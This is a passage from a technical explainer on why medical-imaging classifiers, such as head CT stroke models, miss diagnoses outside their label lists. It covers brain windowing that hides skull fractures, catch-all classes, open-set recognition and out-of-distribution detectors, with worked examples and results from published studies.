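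The paper also reports a check for large errors among accepted images. In 8,250 radiographs from Tübingen, which were also training data, BoneXpert and the original human rating differed by more than 1.8 years in 121 cases. Three of the authors rated these 121 again without seeing the earlier results. BoneXpert differed from their average by more than 1.5 years in six cases, and the original rating did so in 72. This check would have missed errors that BoneXpert and the original rater shared.

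Even without a measured rate, there is good reason to expect the eight-bone rule to reject badly mismatched images. To pass, a photograph of a flower would have to contain at least eight shapes that resemble particular hand bones and give similar ages. A softmax classifier has no such requirement. The rule's disadvantage is that developers have to build detailed anatomical knowledge into the program.

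A similar check for head CT could look for a ring of skull around a brain of plausible size, with the fluid-filled ventricles near the middle. The knee CT would fail this check. Scans of some patients who urgently need a diagnosis might fail too, such as those with a large bleed that has pushed the ventricles to one side, so any scan that fails would have to go to a radiologist without delay. Most scans that show a fractured skull would pass.

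## The unlisted diagnosis: a skull fracture read by a stroke model

A man falls from a ladder, and the emergency department orders a head CT to look for an injury, or for a stroke that might have caused the fall. The scan shows a crack in the skull above his right ear and an undamaged brain. Because it is a head CT with a correct header and ordinary pixel values, it passes every check that would reject an image of a knee. The only mismatch is the diagnosis, since skull fracture is not on the stroke model's list. The stroke score may be low, high or intermediate, and a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from any of these results.

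### A low score answers a narrow question

Suppose the "stroke" or "no stroke" model gives the man's scan a stroke score of 0.03. He has not had a stroke, so the low score is correct. But a doctor would be wrong to take "no stroke" to mean "normal scan", because "no stroke" covers healthy heads, fractures, tumours and everything else that isn't a stroke. A model can be perfectly accurate at detecting strokes without being able to tell these apart.

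In *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings*, Chilamkurthy, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) tested head CT models on 21,095 scans from centres in India. According to the radiology reports, 2,494 of these scans showed a haemorrhage and 1,653 showed a fracture. A perfect haemorrhage model would return "no haemorrhage" for the 18,601 scans without one. The paper doesn't include the number of patients with both findings, but if half of the fractures came with a haemorrhage, about 830 of the 18,601 scans (4.4%) would show a fracture. Anyone who read the model's correct "no haemorrhage" results as "normal" would miss all of these fractures.

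The wording of the classes also matters. If they are infarct, haemorrhage and normal, the same calculation gives "normal", which is false for a broken skull. If they are "stroke" and "no stroke", one of them is correct for any head, including the fractured one. But a network that learned "no stroke" only from normal brains gets the fracture right partly by luck. An image that activates few features may still get a low score because of the bias term described earlier.

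In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) studied this error on chest radiographs. They trained a network on images that showed either no disease or only consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), pleural effusion or an enlarged heart. They left out every image with any of six other conditions, including fractures and pneumothorax. They then measured how well the network's "no disease" output separated healthy patients from patients who had only the omitted conditions. The AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.957 for a network trained on all the conditions.

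Shi and colleagues conclude that such a model may well report "no disease" when an unlisted disease appears alone. The AUROC in that case was 0.937, compared with 0.997 when a listed disease was also present. These figures support a milder warning, because 0.937 is still high and they don't report how many patients would have received a false all-clear at a given threshold.

Another network in the study trained on all the images, but without labels for the six conditions. It matched the fully trained network's 0.957 because it still had the "no disease" label, which was negative for those patients. A network can therefore learn that a scan is abnormal without learning the name of the disease, provided that its training set includes such scans labeled as abnormal.

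### When the score is high or in the middle

A blow that cracks the skull can also tear a blood vessel, so that blood collects between the bone and the membrane around the brain. This is called an extradural haemorrhage. It is bright on CT, like the blood of a haemorrhagic stroke, so a model trained only on haemorrhagic strokes, infarcts and normal heads may well give it a high haemorrhage score. The model would then have detected real bleeding but attributed it to the wrong cause. The score may even help by moving the scan up the queue, but the label "haemorrhagic stroke" could also stop a hurried reader from looking for a fracture.

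Chilamkurthy and colleagues built models that make this kind of mistake. The models return nine scores, for haemorrhage, five types of haemorrhage, two signs of pressure or displacement in the brain, and fracture of the skull vault. Infarct isn't among them, so for these models an ischaemic stroke is the unlisted diagnosis. In an informal check of the results, the researchers found that the models occasionally classified scans with infarcts as haemorrhages. They attribute this to their training labels, which put old and fresh bleeding in one category. Old blood looks dark on CT, and so does an infarct. They give no counts, so the check shows that the error happens but not how often.

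A fracture without bleeding inside the skull could still raise the score, for instance if a network responds to the bright swelling under the scalp. Chilamkurthy and colleagues note that this swelling can accompany a fracture, but they didn't test whether it causes false alarms for haemorrhage.

A middling score, such as 0.45, is harder to interpret. It could come from a thin layer of blood against the bone, a faint early infarct, or a combination of features that the model never learned to classify. The software usually reports only whether the score passes a threshold. For haemorrhage, Chilamkurthy and colleagues give two thresholds. At the lower one, their model found 90% of haemorrhages and falsely flagged 27% of scans without one. At the higher one, it found 83% and falsely flagged 10%. A scan that scored between the two would count as positive in a hospital that used the lower threshold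 and negative in one that used the higher.

### How the brain window hides a fracture

The fracture may be missing from the numbers that reach the network. CT values run from about −1,000 HU for air to about 1,000 for dense bone, but the human eye can distinguish at most about 40 shades of grey, according to *Cerebral ischemia detection using deep learning techniques*. Radiologists therefore spread one part of the range, called a window, over the available greys. A window has a centre, called its level $L$, and a width $W$. As in the clipping and rescaling of head CTs described earlier, values at or below $L-W/2$ become black (0) and values at or above $L+W/2$ become white (1).

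*How to interpret an unenhanced CT Brain scan. Part 1* gives the common window settings. The brain window has a level of 40 and a width of 80, so it covers 0 to 80 HU. The bone window has a level of 500 and a width of 3,000, so it covers −1,000 to 2,000 HU.

A hairline crack is often narrower than a pixel, and the scanner then records roughly the average of the bone and whatever fills the crack. If the bone is at 1,000 HU and the crack contains tissue or blood at 50 HU, a pixel that is half crack has a value of 525 HU.

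| Content of the pixel | CT value (HU) | Brain window | Bone window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tissue | 35 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Fresh blood | 70 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Half bone, half crack | 525 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Intact bone | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In the brain window, the pixel containing the crack and the pixel of intact bone are equally white. The crack would be visible only if bone filled less than about 3% of its pixel. The bone window shows the crack clearly but gives brain tissue and fresh blood almost the same brightness, so neither window can replace the other.

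If two scans of the same head, one before and one after the injury, differ only in pixels that are above 80 HU in both, brain windowing turns them into identical arrays. Any calculation on the windowed scans must then give the same result for both, including the stroke score, the disagreement between ensemble members and the output of any detector of unfamiliar images that uses the windowed scan. A hairline fracture may leave no trace after windowing, though some fractures leave signs such as a wide gap, a displaced piece of bone, scalp swelling, air inside the skull or a haemorrhage.

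Window settings for stroke can be narrower still. *HU to RGB transformation with automatic windows selection for intracranial hemorrhage classification* calls a level of 40 and a width of 80 the normal setting for viewing stroke, but points out that even this range maps many CT values to the same brightness. *How to interpret an unenhanced CT Brain scan* lists a "stroke window" with a width of only 40. This window covers 20 to 60 HU, so fresh blood at 70 HU looks as white as bone.

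Some developers remove the skull from their scans. *A Hybrid Transformer-Convolutional Neural Network for Segmentation of Intracerebral Hemorrhage* and *Uncertainty-aware deep-learning model for prediction of supratentorial hematoma expansion* both describe removing every point below 0 or above 200 HU, cleaning up the remaining edges and applying the brain window. This makes sense for measuring a haemorrhage or predicting its growth. Both models also estimate the uncertainty of their results, but an estimate based on a scan without the skull can't reflect a skull fracture.

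Radiologists change windows as they read. Radiopaedia's *CT head (an approach)* ends with a review of the bones at a level of 600 and a width of 2,800, and says readers should always do this. Skipper, Igra and Davidson (2018), in *Brain imaging for anaesthetists and intensivists*, also say that a full review requires brain, bone and soft-tissue windows. A radiologist's "normal head CT" is therefore based on information that a network given only a brain window never received.

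Developers who want to detect fractures keep bone detail in the model's input. Chilamkurthy and colleagues used three windows as the three channels of each image, including the bone window in the table above. (They list their third window, for blood next to the skull, with a level of 175 and a width of 50. Those settings would make all blood black, so the two numbers are probably swapped.) Thick slices can still weaken the signal. The team resampled scans to slices about 5 mm thick, and a 1 mm crack lying flat within such a slice fills only a fifth of it. The value drops from 1,000 to 810 HU, or from 0.67 to 0.60 in the bone window. The team notes that doctors also have trouble with skull fractures, which are the major abnormality they most often miss on head CT, especially when the crack runs parallel to the slices.

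### What head CT models have on their lists

A bone window only makes the fracture available to the network. If every training label concerns stroke, the network has little reason to keep the difference between cracked and intact bone, and no output with which to report it. Lists for head CT vary widely:

| Model | What it can report | Skull fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Karlı and colleagues | Normal, haemorrhagic stroke, acute and chronic ischaemic stroke | No |
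| Gamble and colleagues | Five types of haemorrhage | No |
| Chilamkurthy and colleagues | Nine findings, mostly haemorrhages | Skull vault only |
| Yoo and colleagues | 16 findings, including haemorrhage and infarct | Yes |

*A Non-contrast Head CT Foundation Model for Comprehensive Neuro-Trauma Triage* (Yoo, Georgescu and colleagues, 2025) presents a foundation model, a large network that developers train broadly and then adapt to particular tasks.

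Fractures are rare on these lists, even in research on head injuries. *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis* (Romeo, Baxevanidis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI and brain CT after injury. Of the 16 on diagnosis, 12 dealt with haemorrhage and only one with skull fractures, where the AUROC was 0.86. The review slightly understates the work on fractures because it excluded preprints and does not include the 2018 study.

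Adding fractures to the list helps, but it takes more labeling and training. Chilamkurthy and colleagues trained a separate network for fractures, using 1,119 scans on which annotators had drawn a box around each fracture. On the 21,095 test scans, the network had an AUROC of 0.924. At a threshold where it detected 90% of vault fractures, it also flagged 23% of the scans without one. Since only 992 scans showed a vault fracture, there were about five false alarms for every fracture found.

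The list still left out fractures outside the skull vault, such as those in the face or the base of the skull. Of the 1,653 scans with a fracture, 661 (40%) had only fractures of this kind. A doctor who knows that the software "detects fractures" might take a low score to mean that these are absent too.

### Longer lists and rarer diseases

Yoo and colleagues used a much longer list of 16 urgent findings, chosen by a neuroradiologist. A language model labelled each scan from its radiology report, so they could train on 23,592 scans without asking doctors to label every one. The average AUROC was 0.875 over the six most important findings and 0.861 over all 16, so including the other ten lowered the average only slightly. In 200 cases that experts checked, the automatic labels were correct 99% of the time for skull fractures but only 80% for infarcts.

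Such a model would be an improvement for the man who fell from the ladder. But its list doesn't include eye injuries, and if they were added, some other condition would still be missing. Each added finding also brings some false alarms of its own. If each of 16 findings had a false alarm rate of 10% and the errors were independent, only 19% of normal scans would produce no false alarm. The true figure would be higher because real errors tend to occur together.

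The main obstacle is the large number of rare diseases. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses a collection of skin photographs from 14,427 cases. The 26 most common conditions accounted for about four fifths of the cases. The remaining fifth covered 199 conditions, with an average of 16 cases each and sometimes only one. A developer who extended the list from 26 to 225 conditions would still have too few examples to teach the network most of the new ones.

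Chest radiograph studies differ in which diagnoses they treat as known. In *CheXseen*, fracture was one of the diseases missing from the training data. Five years later, *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included fracture among 30 known findings and tested the competing systems on six others it had left unlabelled, such as goitre and scoliosis.

### What an "other" class learns

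A developer can instead put all the rare conditions into one catch-all class called "other". Guha Roy and colleagues at Google designed their study to measure how well a model with such a class handles conditions that were not among the class's training examples.

The researchers divided the 199 rare skin conditions into three separate groups: 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test. Every rare condition in the test was therefore absent from training. The researchers point out that this is harder than ordinary practice, where some rare conditions would also have appeared in the training data.

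They tried a single "other" class, which they call a reject bucket, and also gave each of the 68 rare training conditions a class of its own. In the second design, the network's warning score is the sum of the probabilities of all the rare classes:

$$p(\text{out}\mid x) = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{rare}} p(c\mid x)$$

Suppose that a photograph of an unknown condition gets a probability of 0.40 for eczema and 0.10 for each of six rare classes. Eczema is the most probable single answer, but the rare classes add up to 0.60, which could trigger a warning. To encourage this behaviour, the researchers added a second term to the loss:

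$$L = L_{\text{fine}} + \lambda L_{\text{coarse}}$$

Here $L_{\text{fine}}$ is the usual cross-entropy for the exact condition, and $L_{\text{coarse}}$ is the cross-entropy for the simpler question of whether the condition is common or rare. The best value tried for the weight $\lambda$ was 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the network's accuracy on common conditions dropped to 50.5%.

| Method | AUROC for detecting rare conditions | Common cases flagged when 95% of rare cases are found | Accuracy on common conditions |
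|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability, no rare examples | 0.721 | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| One "other" class | 0.756 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| A class for each rare training condition | 0.783 | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| The same, with the common-or-rare term | 0.794 | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| Five varied networks combined | 0.830 | 61.4% | 76.3% |

The "other" class improved detection of conditions the network had never been trained on. But even the best combination would have sent 61.4% of patients with common conditions for a second opinion to find 95% of the rare cases.

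The AUROC rose with the number of rare conditions in training, from 0.731 with 17 conditions to 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with 68. Guha Roy and colleagues take this as a sign that still more would help. But the number of rare cases also grew, from 230 to 1,111, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more conditions from the effect of more cases.

In *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022), two of the researchers describe how they weighed the errors. A wrong diagnosis costs 1 point, whether the true condition is common or rare, and declining to diagnose a common condition costs 0.5. Let $r$ be the probability that the condition is rare, and $a$ the probability that the model's answer is right if it is common. The expected cost of giving a diagnosis is lower when

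$$r + (1-r)(1-a) < 0.5\,(1-r)$$

For $a = 0.9$, this means giving a diagnosis only if $r$ is below about 0.29. Guha Roy and Ren stress that their penalties are simplifications, and the right values would be different for a suspected stroke, where a delay can harm the patient.

Training a stroke model with an "other" class of tumours and abscesses might teach it to detect unusual patches in the brain, which would help little with a crack in the skull. Adding fracture scans would fix that particular gap, but only if preprocessing kept the crack visible.

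### Open-set recognition

Computer scientists study this problem as open-set recognition, the task of classifying cases from known classes and rejecting cases from classes that were absent from training. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) explains that this matters in medical imaging because rare diseases and previously unidentified conditions can turn up at any time.

Scheirer and colleagues gave the problem its standard formal statement in 2013. For a function $f$ that equals 1 where a model recognises a class and 0 elsewhere, they define the open space risk as

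$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S} f(x)\,dx}$$

where $O$ is the space far from all training examples and $S$ is a large region that contains both $O$ and the examples. The risk is high if the model claims a lot of territory in which it has no examples. A good model should keep both this risk and its ordinary error on known classes low:

$$\min_f\ \bigl[R_O(f) + \lambda R_\varepsilon(f)\bigr]$$

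Here $R_\varepsilon$ is the error on training data and $\lambda$ sets its weight. According to *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), this trade-off motivated most later methods. Cross-entropy training of a closed-set classifier includes only the training-error term.

One of the best-known methods is OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016. It replaces the softmax with a version that has an additional "unknown" class. For each known class, the developers record the average logits of correctly classified training images and how far such images usually lie from that average. A new image then receives a weight $w_k$ between 0 and 1 for each class, which is low if the image is unusually far away. OpenMax multiplies each logit by its weight and gives the amount removed to the unknown class:

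$$z'_k = w_k z_k, \qquad z'_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_k (1-w_k)\,z_k$$

In the earlier example, logits of 1.2, 0.3 and 4.1 gave "normal" a probability of 0.93. If the weight for "normal" is 0.5 and the other weights are 1, the logit for "normal" falls to 2.05 and the unknown class also gets 2.05. After the softmax, "normal" and "unknown" each have a probability of 0.38, so no class has a high probability.

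This works only if the image is far from the training examples. A knee radiograph may be, but a head CT with a hairline fracture is nearly the same as a CT of a healthy head, and after brain windowing the two may be identical. The weight for "normal" would then stay close to 1. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports a similar limitation of its own method, which measures how much a network's outputs change when its weights change slightly. The method separates unknown cases poorly when they closely resemble known ones, which the paper attributes to overlap between the classes themselves. Another practical limitation, noted by Shi and colleagues, is that most open-set methods, including OpenMax, assume that the classes compete, whereas many radiology models score several findings independently.

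When a model rejects an unknown disease, a doctor still has to identify it. Some newer systems are designed to name it instead. They train on images together with text, so a user can ask about a disease by name even if the system has no labelled images of it. The CXR-LT challenge tested this ability. The winning entry had an average AUROC of 0.926 on the 30 known findings and 0.807 on the six unlisted ones, which Dong and colleagues attribute to training on images and text. The next two entries reached only 0.671 and 0.590 on the unlisted findings, and the rest did little better than guessing.

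The winner's scores were also poorly suited to yes/no decisions. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect system scores 1. At the challenge's fixed threshold of 0.5, the winner's F1 was 0.352 on the known findings and 0.118 on the unlisted ones. The two groups contain different diseases, so some of the difference may reflect how hard or rare they are. A system of this kind could look for a skull fracture missing from its training labels, but only if a person thought to name that diagnosis.

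## Methods that flag unfamiliar images, and how well they work on medical data

A developer can add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to the stroke model without changing the model itself. The detector computes a familiarity score $s(x)$ for each image $x$ and flags the image if the score falls below a threshold, which developers often set so that 95% of familiar images pass. Finding a score that is reliably lower for unfamiliar images is the hard part. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores, most of which use the classifier's outputs, its internal features, a separate model of familiar images, or extra training on images known to be out of distribution.

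### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

It costs nothing, because the classifier has already computed it, and it works to the extent that unfamiliar images produce narrower margins. But the softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Two other scores keep it. One is the largest logit, and the other is the energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020:

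$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k z_k \qquad\qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The table compares the three scores for the head CT in the earlier worked example and for the imagined knee radiograph whose logits were all 6 lower.

| Image | Logits | Highest probability | Largest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT | 1.2, 0.3, 4.1 | 0.93 | 4.1 | 4.17 |
| Knee radiograph | −4.8, −5.7, −1.9 | 0.93 | −1.9 | −1.83 |

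The highest probability can't separate these two images, but either of the other scores can. The largest logit and the energy score are also nearly the same number. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \max_k z_k - \log p_{\max}$$

and since $p_{\max}$ is at least $1/K$, the last term adds between 0 and $\log K$, or at most 1.10 for three classes. The two scores therefore tend to succeed and fail together.

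All three scores fail when an unfamiliar image strongly activates the features of a listed class. The example in the table overstates how well the logit-based scores work, because a real knee radiograph is unlikely to lower every logit by 6.

### Distances between features

The encoder may keep a difference that the last layer ignores, as it did in Shah's apple-leaf network, so many detectors work with the features instead. The best-known one uses the Mahalanobis distance. Developers pass the training images through the network, record the average feature vector $\mu_c$ for each class $c$, and compute a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features vary and which ones vary together. A new image with features $\mathbf{h}$ gets the score

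$$s(x) = -\min_c\, (\mathbf{h}-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{h}-\mu_c)$$

The closer the image is to the nearest class average, the higher the score. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the distance depend on direction. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 among the training images. An image that differs from the class average by 2 in the first feature has a squared distance of $2^2/2^2 = 1$. If it differs by 2 in the second feature instead, the squared distance is $2^2/0.5^2 = 16$. This weighting makes sense if unfamiliar images differ in ways that familiar ones rarely do, but the method hardly detects images that differ in ways familiar ones already do.

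The nearest-neighbour score drops the assumption that each class forms one tidy cluster:

$$s(x) = -\lVert \mathbf{h}-\mathbf{h}_{(k)}\rVert$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{(k)}$ is the feature vector of the $k$th closest training image. This method needs access to the training examples whenever it scores an image, which Cao and colleagues note can be a problem on small devices or when the training data are private.

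Neither distance helps if the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis score to flag dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was only 0.537, because training had not required the network to learn features that separate cats from dogs.

They also found that irrelevant features can obscure useful ones. When they kept only the directions in feature space that were best for detecting a particular set of unfamiliar photographs, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set made other sets harder to detect, so a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar images the classifier will receive can't choose the right directions in advance.

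### Reconstruction and density models

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from the list. Developers train it only on familiar images, in the hope that it will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. For an image with $n$ pixel values $x_i$ and rebuilt values $\hat{x}_i$, the score is

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

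This score averages squared error over the whole image, so it can miss small abnormalities. Suppose a crack in the skull covers 50 of the 65,536 pixels in a head CT slice, and the autoencoder fills it in with bone, making each of those pixels wrong by 0.5. The crack adds about 0.0002 to the score. A slight blur that makes every pixel wrong by 0.02 adds 0.0004, about twice as much. An autoencoder can also rebuild an unfamiliar image well because the image is simple, which gives that image a low score.

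A density model estimates how probable an image is among the training images, and $s(x) = \log p(x)$ serves as the score. Graham and colleagues' model of typical head CTs, described earlier, is of this general type. A probability density depends on the units in which the data are recorded. Suppose brightness $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every value has a density of 1. If the software stores $y = x^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{y})$. A dark image with $x = 0.1$ then has a density of 5.0, and a bright one with $x = 0.9$ has a density of 0.56. The dark image now seems nine times as typical as the bright one, although the images themselves haven't changed.

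A density model that fits familiar images more closely isn't necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues fitted bell curves to the features of everyday photographs. As they deliberately made the fit worse, detection steadily improved. In another test, models that assigned higher probability to familiar photographs of faces were not consistently better at detecting pictures of other things.

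### Training with outlier images

The methods so far learn only from familiar images. Outlier exposure adds images that don't belong, called outliers, and trains the classifier to be undecided about them:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\,\ell(f(x),y) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{out}}\,\ell(f(x'),u)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for image $x$, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers, and $u$ is a target that gives each of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$. For independent sigmoid outputs, the natural target is 0 for every finding. Hein and colleagues' training on noise, described earlier, used the same idea.

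The weakness of training on outliers is that developers have to choose them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, and used images of cups and skyscrapers to teach it an extra class for unfamiliar objects. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines.

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at classifying images it ought to handle. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested networks on photographs of familiar objects with changes such as noise or an unusual style. Accuracy was more than 10% lower for the network trained with outliers than for an ordinary one. A stroke model trained with outliers might similarly lose accuracy on head CTs from a new scanner.

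### A chest X-ray model given hands and other radiographs

*A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) reports the most direct test of these methods on images of the wrong body part. Wollek, Willem and colleagues started with CheXnet, a widely used network with a separate sigmoid output for each of 14 findings on chest radiographs. They added a fifteenth output for "no finding" and trained the network on 78,468 chest radiographs.

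The unfamiliar test images came from three public collections, with 3,860 taken from each. IRMA covers a mixture of body parts, but its chest images were removed. MURA contains images of upper-limb bones, and Bone Age contains images of children's hands. The familiar test images were 22,433 chest radiographs.

In-distribution voting depends on the "no finding" output. The training data also includes images that aren't chest radiographs, with a target of 0 for all 15 outputs. A healthy chest should score high on "no finding" and a diseased chest on some disease, so low scores on every output suggest that the image isn't of a chest. The method accepts an image if at least one output exceeds the threshold for its class.

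| Method | Mixed body parts | Upper limbs | Hands | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXnet without a detector | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Extra training on rotated and shifted images | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.439 | 0.476 |
| Energy score | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.724 |
| Largest logit | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.726 |
| Voting, trained with photographs | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.913 |
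| Mahalanobis distance | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| Voting, trained with photographs and radiographs | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The first row doesn't show that CheXnet gave unfamiliar images high scores. Wollek and colleagues report that CheXnet had a false positive rate of 100% without a detector, and they write in a figure caption that it classified every unfamiliar image as lung disease. But a system with no rule for rejecting images accepts all of them, and a detector that treats every image alike has an AUROC of 0.5 by definition. Both values would have been the same if every hand image had scored 0.02 on every finding.

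The row for the largest logit is better evidence, because it uses CheXnet's own outputs. In about 73% of random pairs, the chest radiograph had a higher top logit than the image of another body part. The sigmoid rises with the logit, so the top probabilities must follow much the same pattern. The scores therefore give some indication that an image is unfamiliar, but the wrong body part scored higher in more than a quarter of pairs. The paper doesn't give the distribution of the scores, so we don't know what proportion of hands or elbows scored above, say, 0.9.

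The Mahalanobis distance did much better than the logits when training included no outliers. Wollek and colleagues think this suggests that CheXnet's features still distinguished chests from other body parts, but its outputs had been fitted too closely to the training labels.

The variety of the training outliers mattered more than their resemblance to radiographs. After training with 8,179 hand radiographs, the voting method detected other hands perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.711 on the mixed body parts. Training with 3,088 everyday photographs, which look nothing like radiographs, raised this to 0.938. This result is more encouraging than Li and colleagues' experiment with keyboards and porcupines, but the tasks are very different, since an image of a limb differs much more from one of a chest than an image of a hamster does from one of a porcupine.

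The best result, 0.999, came from using 1,544 photographs and 1,544 IRMA radiographs as outliers. The IRMA test images came from the same collection as the outlier radiographs, which probably inflates the 0.998 in the first column. The upper-limb and hand test images came from separate collections, but the IRMA outliers cover a mixture of body parts and may well include some arms and hands.

Adding a small number of outliers did not clearly harm the diagnosis of chest diseases. The average AUROC over the 15 outputs was 0.833 with the best mixture and 0.830 without outliers. It fell to 0.802 when the outliers were 217,818 photographs, nearly three times the number of chest radiographs. Wollek and colleagues tested only one type of classifier, and a radiographer would recognise every unfamiliar image in the experiment at a glance. They didn't test a chest radiograph with an unlisted disease.

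### Chest diseases held back from training

Cao and colleagues had already run that harder test in 2020. They trained a network on 10 of the 14 findings in a large collection of frontal chest radiographs and held back enlarged heart, nodule, mass and pneumothorax. They did the same with side views from another collection. The detectors they compared included the highest probability, the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and several autoencoders.

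Each detector could use examples of one of the four held-back diseases to set its threshold and then had to flag the other three. Half of the test images were familiar, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across repeated trials, no method was significantly more accurate than guessing on either frontal or side views. Many of the same methods were adequate at flagging unrelated images and chest radiographs taken from the wrong angle.

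The result is strong but slightly narrower than it sounds, because accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the score. A threshold that suits nodules may be wrong for an enlarged heart, even if both score as somewhat unusual. The autoencoders also used images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, in which a nodule one centimetre wide covers only a pixel or two.

Shi and colleagues reported a much higher AUROC of 0.937 for unlisted chest diseases, as described in the previous section, but they were separating patients with an unlisted disease from healthy patients. In Cao and colleagues' test, the familiar images also showed ten other diseases, so an abnormal appearance was not enough to mark an image as unfamiliar.

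Cao and colleagues found that the best detector, on average across all their tests, was a simple classifier that learned from examples to separate familiar from unfamiliar images by their features. They still advise users of such detectors to be careful with images very close to the training data.

### Tissue slides, surgical video and brain MRI

OpenMIBOOD, the set of test collections by Gutbrod and colleagues, gives a broader and more recent picture. They compared 24 detectors that developers can add to a finished network, and they used three networks:

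- The first classifies cells on tissue slides as dividing cells, lookalikes or neither. Its near-OOD images show other types of cancer, some of them from dogs, and its far-OOD images show cells from unrelated tests.
- The second identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. Its near-OOD images show different instruments or operations, and its far-OOD images show bowel polyps and eye surgery.
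- The third separates Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition on brain MRI. Its near-OOD images show strokes, tumours and CT scans of the same people, and its far-OOD images show hearts and abdomens.

The table gives the AUROC on near-OOD and then far-OOD images for six of the detectors.

| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain MRI | Average, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.569 / 0.845 | 0.402 / 0.343 | 0.494 / 0.697 | 0.488 |
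| Highest probability | 0.559 / 0.809 | 0.502 / 0.325 | 0.535 / 0.785 | 0.532 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.616 / 0.902 | 0.554 / 0.378 | 0.977 / 1.000 | 0.716 |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 0.632 / 0.909 | 0.765 / 0.515 | 0.962 / 1.000 | 0.786 |
| ViM | 0.627 / 0.848 | 0.811 / 0.553 | 0.984 / 1.000 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.918 / 1.000 | 0.971 / 0.985 | 0.995 / 1.000 | 0.961 |

ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far an image's features stray in directions where the training images vary little.

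On near-OOD images, the scores based on outputs were close to guessing. Scores based on features did better on medical images, but Gutbrod and colleagues found that scores based on probabilities and logits generally did better on everyday photographs. They suggest that medical images may form more compact clusters of features because they vary less and have fewer classes, but they leave the explanation open. A detector that does well on photographs may therefore do poorly on medical images.

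The surgical network was more confident when it labelled unfamiliar instruments as graspers than when it used that label in its own videos. Its average confidence in "grasper" was 79% in its own videos, counting both correct and incorrect labels, and 94% in video of robotic surgery on pigs' kidneys, which showed instruments it had never been trained on. The features of the robotic instruments were close to those of graspers, and the network seems to have used that label for anything that didn't clearly belong to another class.

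Gutbrod and colleagues call the strong result in the last row of the table potentially misleading. The detector adds up Mahalanobis distances from many layers, including early ones that respond to edges and colours, so it is very sensitive to a change of scanner. It separated one type of canine tumour almost perfectly when the scanner and hospital had also changed. Its performance dropped sharply on a human tumour from the same hospital and scanner as the training images, where only the type of cell was new. The detector also had an advantage because its layer weights came from examples that included unfamiliar images.

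The high scores on brain MRI warrant the same caution. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.962 for the near-OOD stroke scans and 0.963 for scans that differed only in the scanner or MRI sequence. The stroke scans came from a separate project, so the detector may have responded to how they were acquired rather than to the strokes.

Most detectors also missed moderate smoke in the surgical videos. The smoke often drifted across parts of the picture without instruments, and Gutbrod and colleagues think that the network, which had learned to detect instruments, barely represents the background in its features. A stroke model's features may likewise barely represent a crack at the edge of the head.

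### Ink, colour charts and the invisible gorilla

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) followed up the idea that a detector depends on what the classifier has learned to look for. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to see a person in a black gorilla suit. People are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

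Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without pen marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on photographs that contained ink or a colour chart. They grouped these marks by whether their colour was close to the reddish brown of an average lesion.

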